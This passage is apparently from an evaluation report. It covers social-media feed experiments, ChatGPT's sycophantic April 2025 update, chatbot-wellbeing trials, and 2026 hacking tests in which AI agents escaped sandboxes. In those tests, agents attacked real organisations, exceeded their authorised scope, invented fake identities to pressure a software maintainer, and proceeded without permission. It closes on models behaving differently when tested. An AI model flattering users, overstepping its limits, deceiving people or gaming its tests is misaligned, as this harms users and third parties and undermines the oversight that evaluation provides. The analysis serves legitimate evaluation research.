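The experiments' results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Stray and colleagues' reduction of 0.027 standard deviations is about the size of the margin of error in the 2020 experiment. If a chronological feed had an effect of that size on Facebook users, Guess and colleagues would probably have reported no significant difference.

The experiments also changed the feeds in different ways. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out, such as those of more political content and less incivility. Piccardi and colleagues altered only the hostile posts, and almost eliminated them for one group. A null result for chronological feeds is therefore weak evidence about what a better ranking algorithm could do.

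People's past use of the platform also matters, as it does for doctors who lose an algorithm they are used to. The Facebook users already had ranked feeds before the experiment, and Guess and colleagues measured only the effect of switching ranking off. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about followed accounts, that experiment could have found no effect even if ranking had influenced people's opinions years earlier.

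Other differences are harder to separate. X has more political content than most platforms, it changed owners in 2022, and its algorithm may favour different posts from Facebook's. Gauthier and colleagues also asked about current events, and people may change their minds about those more easily than they change their feelings about a party.

### One user or every user

None of these experiments shows what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. In Guess and colleagues' experiment, a user with a chronological feed still had friends with ranked feeds and still read posts written for an audience with ranked feeds. This is the same kind of interference that occurs when jobseekers compete for the same vacancies.

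Let Y(own, others) be a user's outcome. "Own" is 1 if the user has a chronological feed and 0 if they have a ranked one, and "others" records the same thing for everybody else. There are then two different estimands:

- Effect of switching one user: Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)
- Effect of switching everyone: Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

The effect of switching everyone to a chronological feed equals the effect of switching one user plus Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), the effect on a user who has a chronological feed when everyone else switches to one too. An experiment on a small fraction of users estimates only the effect of switching one user, even if thousands take part.

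On a hypothetical platform, people write more hostile posts if the ranking algorithm gives those posts a larger audience. When everyone has a ranked feed, 10 of every 50 posts are hostile, compared with 4 when everyone has a chronological feed. For simplicity, a user's own feed setting changes the order of the posts but not how many hostile ones they read. Each user's dislike of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 40 plus 2 for each hostile post in every 50 they read.

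| User's own feed | Everyone else's feed | Hostile posts per 50 | User's dislike of the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | Ranked | 10 | 60 |
| Chronological | Ranked | 10 | 60 |
| Ranked | Chronological | 4 | 48 |
| Chronological | Chronological | 4 | 48 |

The effect is 60 − 60 = 0 from switching one user and 48 − 60 = −12 from switching everyone. An ordinary experiment would correctly find no effect on the individual, but the company would be wrong to conclude from this that its algorithm does no harm.

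Putting half of all users in the experiment wouldn't help. Writers might then produce 7 hostile posts in 50, and dislike would fall to 54 in both groups, so the difference between the groups would still be zero.

Nobody knows how large this effect is on a real platform. It depends partly on whether hostile posts get more engagement, and the evidence on that is mixed. Stray and colleagues cite several studies in which toxic posts, or posts hostile to the other side, got more engagement. But Piccardi and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones.

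Cunningham roughly estimates that social media's total effect on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure, because the experiments changed only some of the content, for a short time, and for isolated users. Their small results are therefore compatible with a large effect on society, but they aren't evidence for one. He doubts that social media is the main cause of polarisation in the US, because polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, it rose most among people who were less likely to be online, and many other countries have not had a similar increase.

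Stray and colleagues expect their alternative feeds to reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopts them, partly because users would have a reason to change what they post. That seems plausible, but some users might instead learn to write hostile posts that the software classifies as constructive. Switching everyone could then have a smaller effect than switching one user.

### Randomising whole places

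Researchers can better estimate the effect of switching everyone by randomising clusters, meaning groups of people who mostly influence each other. A platform could give everyone in one city a chronological feed and leave another city's feeds unchanged. Most of a user's local friends would then have the same kind of feed as the user.

The cost is a loss of precision, because people in the same city tend to be alike and local events affect them together. Survey statisticians estimate this loss with the design effect:

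design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people per cluster, and ρ, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation between people that comes from differences between clusters. Dividing the actual sample size by the design effect gives the number of independently randomised people who would provide the same precision.

An experiment that randomises 20,000 users individually has a margin of error of about 0.03 standard deviations, similar to that of the 2020 Facebook experiment. If the experiment instead randomises 20 cities with 1,000 participants each, and ρ is only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The experiment is then as precise as one with about 1,800 independent users, and its margin of error grows to about 0.09, three times the effect that Stray and colleagues found.

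Adding more users in the same cities would barely reduce the margin of error, which would be almost 0.09 even with a million participants per city. With 200 towns of 100 participants each, it would be about 0.04, but people in small towns have more contacts elsewhere, so more interference would remain. Surveying participants before the change and adjusting for their earlier answers would make any of these designs more precise.

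Randomising by city would also miss the mechanism in the example, because a politician or activist with a national audience won't write differently when only one city has a new feed. Randomising by country would deal with this better, at least where countries don't share a language, but there are few countries and they differ a lot. With three countries in each group, one unexpected election could determine the result.

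A platform could learn more by varying the proportion of users it switches to the chronological feed, for example by randomly assigning cities to 0%, 50% or 100%. Comparing users within the 50% cities would show the effect of a person's own feed, and comparing chronological users between the 50% and 100% cities would show the effect of their neighbours' feeds. This design needs even more clusters than a simple comparison, and only the platform can run it.

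Meta's emergency measures in 2020 applied to the whole platform, which is the kind of change that matters for policy. But because everyone got them at about the same time, there was no comparison group, and the election may also have changed what people posted and read. A company that already plans to introduce a feature gradually could randomize the order of countries or regions with little extra effort.

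### Simulated platforms

In a simulation, a researcher can change everyone's feed and then change it back. Some recent simulations use a language model to play each user. The researcher gives every simulated user, or agent, a description that might include age, politics and interests. A ranking rule selects posts for the agent to read, and the language model determines whether the agent likes, shares or answers them, or writes something new. The rule then selects the next round from a pool that includes the new posts.

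Such a simulation can calculate both estimands above because its agents influence one another. But the language model determines the size of that influence, and there is often nothing to compare it with. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) describes a well-known early simulation that put 25 agents in a small town and had human evaluators rank how believable their behaviour was. Believable behaviour can still be wrong on average. The simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' chatbot study also acted plausibly, but they were more accurate and more uniform than real people.

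A better test would simulate an experiment that has already taken place, such as Gauthier and colleagues' study of X, and compare the results. The language model's training data may include the experiment, so the test would have to use results that appeared after the model was trained. Even a simulation that reproduced the effect of switching one user's feed could be wrong about the effect of switching everyone's, and there is hardly any real evidence to check that against.

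### RehearsalBench and simulated organisations

Simulations of an organisation can be easier to check, because organisations keep records of their routine work. RehearsalBench, released in November 2026, simulates bank call centres to test whether language models can choose useful changes to a call centre and predict their effects. Siddiqui and Perera give the example of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which announced in July 2025 that an AI voice bot would replace 45 jobs. The union reported rising call volumes, and the bank reversed the decision in August.

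The simulated callers follow statistical rules and are not language models. Siddiqui and Perera used real call records to estimate how often people call, how long a call takes, how long callers wait before hanging up, and how often they call again. The simulation includes a simple kind of interference, since each call that occupies an employee makes other callers wait longer. It also runs every plan on the same sequence of calls, so a difference between two plans can't come from one having a busier week.

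To validate the simulator, Siddiqui and Perera estimated these rules from one bank's records for January to June 1999 and compared the results with the records for July to December. They also tested it on a different bank's records from 2001 to 2003. In both cases, the simulator reproduced overall outcomes such as waiting times and the proportion of callers who hung up.

This is good evidence that it can represent an ordinary call centre of that period, but not evidence about AI, because neither bank's records include an AI voice agent. Siddiqui and Perera drew the effects of the AI tools from ranges based on published research, or on assumptions where they found none. For example, they assumed that a voice agent would handle 14% to 36% of calls without staff.

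Ten language models then advised 14 fictional banks and forecast the effects of a fixed list of changes. All of them got the direction of the effects right on average, but they predicted some effects to be larger than they were in the simulator. They predicted that a voice agent would increase repeat calls by about 0.5 percentage points, while the increase in the simulator was 0.1. Siddiqui and Perera call this a roughly fivefold overestimate, but the simulator's figure depends on their own assumptions about voice agents. If real voice agents frustrate callers more than Siddiqui and Perera assumed, the models' forecast may be more accurate than the simulator's figure.

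Siddiqui and Perera also checked the benchmark against real events. They gave models disguised descriptions of 33 real changes in organisations and compared the forecasts with what had happened. Models that forecast well in the simulation also tended to forecast the real changes well. The rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both, but the confidence interval is wide (0.50 to 0.92). The correlation may also partly reflect how well the models estimate their own uncertainty.

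This comparison supports using RehearsalBench to choose between models as forecasters. It does not show that the simulated effects are the right size, because an inaccurate simulator can still rank the models correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether a plan that does well in the simulator also does well in a working call centre. Only a third of the real changes involved call centres. Outsiders also can't inspect the simulator, because Siddiqui and Perera keep its code private.

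The simulator also leaves out some ways people adapt. In its description of a voice agent, callers don't gradually learn to ask for a human straight away, and employees don't resign because only the difficult calls are left. A manager could still use it to find out whether a plan would fail even under favourable assumptions, or which assumption matters most. The manager could then test that assumption in a small trial.

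### The Digital Services Act

The European Union requires some evaluation of platforms. The strictest rules of its Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their operators must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including foreseeable harm to elections, public debate, fundamental rights and children. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, such as changing a ranking algorithm. They must also offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling the user.

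A risk to an election is a risk to a whole society, so the relevant estimand seems to be the effect of a feed on everyone at once. The law does not prescribe how to measure it. If a company reported a well-run experiment that found no effect on individual users, a regulator would need to know that the feed could still affect society as a whole. Offering people a feed without profiling doesn't change what others write if few people choose it.

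Each company must also pay for an independent audit every year. The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Auditors check whether a company has met its obligations, such as carrying out a risk assessment and acting on it. A company can pass this kind of audit even if no one has measured how its feed affects people.

The DSA's rules on data access could help. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks. Bagchi and colleagues argue that such laws, if properly enforced, could allow independent audits of platforms, and they want companies to consistently disclose major changes to their algorithms. With a dated record of changes, researchers could have accounted for the 2020 emergency measures in their analysis. But access to data does not let researchers change anyone's feed, so for experiments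 they still need browser extensions, a setting like X's or the company's cooperation.

Some DSA enforcement has concerned transparency. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the law, for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. The decision did not establish that X's ranking algorithm had harmed anyone.

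In January 2026, the Commission used the same law to begin investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, a chatbot that can also generate images, to its platform. The concerns included sexualised images of real people. The Commission also extended an older investigation of X's recommendations to cover X's use of Grok to rank posts.

The law's strictest rules cover only search engines and platforms that distribute users' content, so they apply less clearly to a chatbot that isn't part of a social network. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's web search had about 120 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for those rules. But a risk assessment limited to search would leave out the conversations in which ChatGPT answers without searching.

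## ChatGPT's flattering update: user approval as a measure of safety

A chatbot can learn from its users' approval much as a social media feed learns from their clicks. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model was sycophantic, the term researchers use for this behaviour: it flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive plans. The update had passed OpenAI's tests, including a live comparison with real users, but the company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

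### What changed, and what OpenAI checked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such an update. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. The signals cover, for example, whether answers are correct and safe, and whether users like them.

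The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

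Before release, the update went through four kinds of check:

- Offline tests used fixed sets of prompts to measure things like maths, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, along with answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide.
- Expert testers held conversations with the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for.
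- In a live comparison, or A/B test, a small number of users got the new version. OpenAI looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. They seemed to like the update.

None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it. Such a test was feasible, since the rival company Anthropic had developed one in 2022 (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that several candidate versions reached the live comparison. Users preferred the answers of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong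 conversations and to validate the user.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few testers' impressions, and it relied on the numbers. Trusting numbers over impressions is often right. In Dane County, the commissioner was sure that the risk score improved his decisions, but the trial found no sign that it changed outcomes. However, the numbers for HH measured whether people liked it, which was not what worried the testers.

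Complaints began at once. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version was also a flawed baseline. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the late-March version OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI kept that version to preserve gains in maths, science and coding. A live comparison measures only the difference between a new version and the one already in use. If every update flatters users slightly more than the last, each can pass, and no single test will show the total increase.

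### Approval as both target and test

OpenAI used user approval both to train ChatGPT and to test it. Users rewarded agreement with a thumbs-up, and training made agreement more common. The company then compared versions partly by thumbs-up ratings and took the higher score as evidence of a better product. A test can't independently check training if both rely on the same measure. Approval is a proxy for whether ChatGPT helps people, and a model that has learned to earn approval can raise its score without helping them more. Training on these ratings is also a case of performative prediction, because the model influences the ratings it learns from.

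The live comparison would have another weakness even if approval were a good proxy for most people. The invented figures below describe a test with 10,000 users on each version, including 100 who are vulnerable, for example because they are prone to delusions.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Other users who return daily (of 9,900) | 6,930 (70%) | 7,227 (73%) |
| Vulnerable users who return daily (of 100) | 60 (60%) | 80 (80%) |
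| All users who return daily | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Users who come to serious harm | 2 | 6 |

The new version has a clearly higher daily return rate, and a gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also triples the number of people who come to serious harm. Some of those people add to its lead, because someone caught up in a delusion may talk to the chatbot every day. But even if all 100 vulnerable users had abandoned the new version, 72.3% of users would still have returned daily, more than with the old version.

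Even if the company recorded the harm, a difference between 2 and 6 cases could easily be luck in a test of this size. Testing each version on about 40,000 users would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in rates this large. That is a small number for a company that had 500 million weekly users at the time. If the new version reached all of them, 4 extra cases per 10,000 would mean 200,000 people. A company could also set a limit on harm in advance, as the Swedish breast-screening researchers did for interval cancers, so that higher approval could not compensate for exceeding it.

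In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but not much with a user who becomes dependent on the chatbot and stays satisfied for months. Patient satisfaction was also a poor guide in the Nairobi clinics.

### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

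The complaints in April showed that many users disliked the update, but not that it had harmed anyone. The best evidence that flattery changes people's judgement is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026).

Researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The community's rate is zero because of how the posts were chosen, so the difference is not a fair measure of how much more flattering models are than people in general. It does show that the models often excuse conduct that a crowd condemns.

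Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants each discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. They were randomly assigned to a version that endorsed what they had done or one that disapproved of it. The flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

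People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. They also rated its answers as 9% better and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. So the measures that a live comparison records improved even though people became less willing to repair the relationship. In another experiment, participants read an answer labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. They trusted the answer less when it was labelled as AI, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much, which suggests that labelling AI output would not solve the problem.

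These results concern people's intentions straight after one conversation, not what they later did. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. The gap could therefore come partly from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. Some participants may also have been right not to apologise, since the live study deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). That objection doesn't apply to the hypothetical scenarios, where the crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects there were larger.

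### Four weeks with a chatbot

A single conversation can't show whether people become lonely or dependent. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe. Participants had to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations:

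| | Topics of their choice | Personal topics | Non-personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Neutral voice | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Engaging voice | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Surveys measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being separated from it) and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences).

After four weeks, participants were on average very slightly less lonely and also socialised very slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

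The random assignment does allow comparisons between kinds of chatbot. Fang and colleagues report that people given either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people given text, after adjusting for how long they used the chatbot. But that adjustment partly undoes the benefit of randomising, because the voice affected how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. People in different groups who used the chatbot equally may therefore differ in other ways. The differences in outcomes were also tiny, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries summarise the finding as voice making no difference.

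The most widely repeated result is that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial. But the trial didn't randomise the amount of use, and people who are becoming lonelier may turn to a chatbot more. Use was also light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The trial took place in the autumn of 2024, before the flattering update, so it can't show how that version affected users.

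### Two weeks without one

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Between May and July, they paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services and checked whether anyone had used ChatGPT on another device. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks.

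Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small and only just statistically significant effect (p = 0.03). Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Emotional state and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly.

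The dropout rates weaken this result. By the end of two weeks, 26% of the one-day group had left, compared with 14% of the two-week group, which had $80 at stake. The comparison would be biased if the people who left the one-day group were unusually lonely or content. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for this and got similar estimates, but reweighting only corrects for differences they recorded. Participants also knew which group they were in, and someone who has just given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. The study included only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. METR had a similar problem with developers who refused to work without AI.

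The benefit of stopping did not vary with how much time people had been spending on AI each day, although it was larger for those who had used ChatGPT for longer. If heavy use caused loneliness, heavy users should have gained most from stopping. The result therefore makes it somewhat more likely that loneliness led to heavy use in the earlier MIT trial, and not the other way round.

Evidence on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up found the word games more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, found that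 sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. The study was observational, and only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

None of these trials isolates the effect of flattery. Zhao and colleagues cite one longitudinal study of flattery, by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026). According to its title, sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. Zhao and colleagues add that the study found little change in psychological well-being.

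### Counting crises in conversation logs

Trials with a few hundred people will rarely include anyone who has a psychotic episode. A company with hundreds of millions of users can look for such events in its logs, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in spring 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for psychological distress. The journalists found nearly 50 people who had had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Evaluators can learn from these cases what to look for, but can't use them to estimate how common such crises are.

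OpenAI published its first estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025. Staff wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, which outside clinicians reviewed, and then estimated how many users and messages met them. The last column applies the percentages to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* does.

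| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs, so they do not add up to a total.

A problem that affects 7 in 10,000 ChatGPT users could involve more people than live in many large cities, yet it would barely change an average satisfaction score.

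Both are also uncertain, because software that searches for something this rare can flag more false cases than real ones, as in the Amsterdam example. A stricter setting reduces false alarms but misses more people in distress, especially those who only hint at it. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and says small differences in method can change its figures significantly.

Clinicians can correct the estimate by reading a random sample of flagged conversations and counting the false alarms. Missed cases are harder to find because they are scattered among millions of ordinary conversations, and a reviewer might read thousands without seeing one.

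Even a perfect count would not show what ChatGPT caused. Some people experience psychosis or think about suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, and many of them will be among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The count could also rise because the product had improved and people in trouble confided in it more, or fall because people harmed by it had stopped using it, gone into hospital or died. The estimates also date from after the release of GPT-5, a less flattering model that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for April, so the data can't show whether the flattering update increased the number of crises.

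The live comparison could help here if OpenAI changed its measure to the rate of flagged conversations. It could give two versions to large random groups for several weeks and compare the rates. False alarms would matter less because they should be about equally common in both groups. But one version might produce more of them if it encouraged people to write more, or more emotionally, so clinicians would still need to check a sample without knowing which version each person had used.

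### Who can check the figures

OpenAI wrote the definitions, chose the clinicians, ran the measurements and decided what to publish. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the conversations. Privacy is a good reason not to publish them, but an independent team could still examine a sample under supervision.

The company also has a large financial interest in the answer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the month of the estimates, the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says people's return to ChatGPT shows that it is useful, which is the same inference that failed in April.

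Researchers can partly work around the problem. Fang and colleagues got access by collaborating with OpenAI, which employed 4 of the paper's 11 authors. Zhao and colleagues asked participants for their own usage records, which required no permission from the company, and 326 shared them. But volunteers are unlikely to include many people in crisis. Anyone can test how a model responds to a scripted conversation, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require such tests for sycophancy before release.

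### What OpenAI changed, and how well it worked

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when live comparisons look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to let volunteers try some versions early. In September 2025 it began sending some conversations showing acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It also introduced reminders to take breaks.

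An October update to GPT-5 targeted conversations about mental health. OpenAI tested it on deliberately difficult examples. Software graded answers from the updated version and the August version of GPT-5, while clinicians compared the updated version with GPT-4o.

| Topic | Failures, August GPT-5 (software) | Failures, October GPT-5 (software) | Reduction (software) | Reduction from GPT-4o (clinicians) |
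|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | 42% |

Both methods showed an improvement, but the software measured a much larger one on two of the three topics. This is surprising because the clinicians' baseline, GPT-4o, was supposed to be worse than the August version of GPT-5, so they should have seen the larger change. The two methods may have used different conversations, which could explain some of the gap. Another possible reason is that OpenAI used the same written definitions to teach the model and to track its progress. A model can learn to meet written definitions more fully than it meets a psychiatrist's standards, just as GPT-4o had learned to give answers that earned a thumbs-up from users. The clinicians' judgement was also an uncertain standard, since they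 agreed with one another on only 71–77% of answers.

Outside tests support the claim of progress. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and giving specific advice, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI reports more than 95% reliability in its own tests of long conversations. The MIT laboratory that had worked on the four-week trial found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. All these tests are about a year old, and they measure the model's responses but not their effects on users.

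Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October, Altman had said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users can now choose its personality, including a "friendly" one.

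## Agent tests in 2026 that reached real organisations

An AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can do damage during a safety test, whereas a chatbot that fails one has usually only written a bad answer that nobody but the tester reads. Developers therefore usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with made-up companies and data.

Such a test depends on the assumptions that the agent can't affect anyone outside the test and that it behaves as it would in ordinary use. In the summer of 2026, agents in several tests attacked real organisations. Their recorded reasoning also gave reason to doubt that they were behaving as they would in ordinary use.

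### How the agents got out

The tests all measured hacking skills. In a typical one, the agent has to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Testers often switch off the filters that block misuse in the public product so they can measure the most the model can do.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the environments for developing and testing models need better security as the models become more capable.

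Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during six of those runs, the earliest in April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed the break-ins.

A contractor, Irregular, had provided the test environment. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, so it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, a model put malicious software in a public code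 library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

In August, OpenAI reported that one of its models had also broken into a real website during a test by Irregular, again because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. A separate incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models.

| Models and tester | Made public | Outsiders affected | Internet access |
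|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, in an isolated environment | 21 July | Hugging Face | Agents broke out |
| Anthropic's, with Irregular | 30 July | Three organisations, and others that ran the malicious software | On by mistake |
| OpenAI's, with Irregular | 4 August | One website | On by mistake |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's, at AISI | By 4 August | Users of GitHub, a site for sharing code | On deliberately |

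After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two cases in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. The later cases add less evidence than their number suggests, because both of Irregular's came from the same testing environment. But they show that one contractor's mistake can affect rival developers at once. Anthropic later identified a fourth incident, also in a test built by the same partner. Anthropic says a wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious. How reassuring that is depends on how well Claude recognises misconduct by Claude models.

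Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had a working connection, so the chance that an agent will attack a real system when it can is unknown and could be much higher.

### Live internet or simulation?

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

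In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

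Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds (21%), compared with 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models.

These percentages are poor estimates of how each model would behave on its own, because the runs interfered with one another. One agent left public accounts and messages that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left behind. Testers can't reset the internet before each run, as they can a simulated network.

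Faulty instructions in some runs also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to leave the permitted area to solve the challenge. They can't be the whole explanation, since agents went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

The software developer Simon Willison found the agents' use of the network entirely unsurprising, but he was surprised that AISI had not restricted their access to it. AISI accepts much of this criticism. It had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

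In September, AISI reported on fully simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. Astra attacked simulated outsiders without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The simulation let AISI study much the same behaviour as in July without exposing anyone to it. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's documentation also describes independent simulated tests in which Astra created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and then carried on without getting it.

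OpenAI, however, says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and cites a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings may be correct, because an agent can behave well in routine programming and still exceed its scope when its task is to hack something.

A comparison of two models also depends on whether evaluators count attempted or completed attacks. Suppose both models attempt an attack in 20% of runs, but one succeeds in a quarter of its attempts and the other in all of them. Their completion rates would be 5% and 20%, despite no difference in willingness to attack. Evaluators should report attempts and completions separately.

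A simulated maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one. The July incident provided some evidence about a real maintainer, but that person had not agreed to take part. Researchers could gather such evidence with consent by recruiting maintainers and warning them that a fake request may arrive during the next few months.

The case for open internet access in hacking tests seems weak. Agents can download tools from a list of permitted sites, which makes the tests somewhat less realistic but exposes far fewer people. AISI is now building finer network controls, and requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

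### When an agent suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether it is in a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises one, test results will be too good. Let *a* be the rate of misconduct when the model thinks it is in a test, *b* the rate when it thinks the situation is real, and *p* the share of cases it takes for tests. Then:

rate of misconduct = p × a + (1 − p) × b

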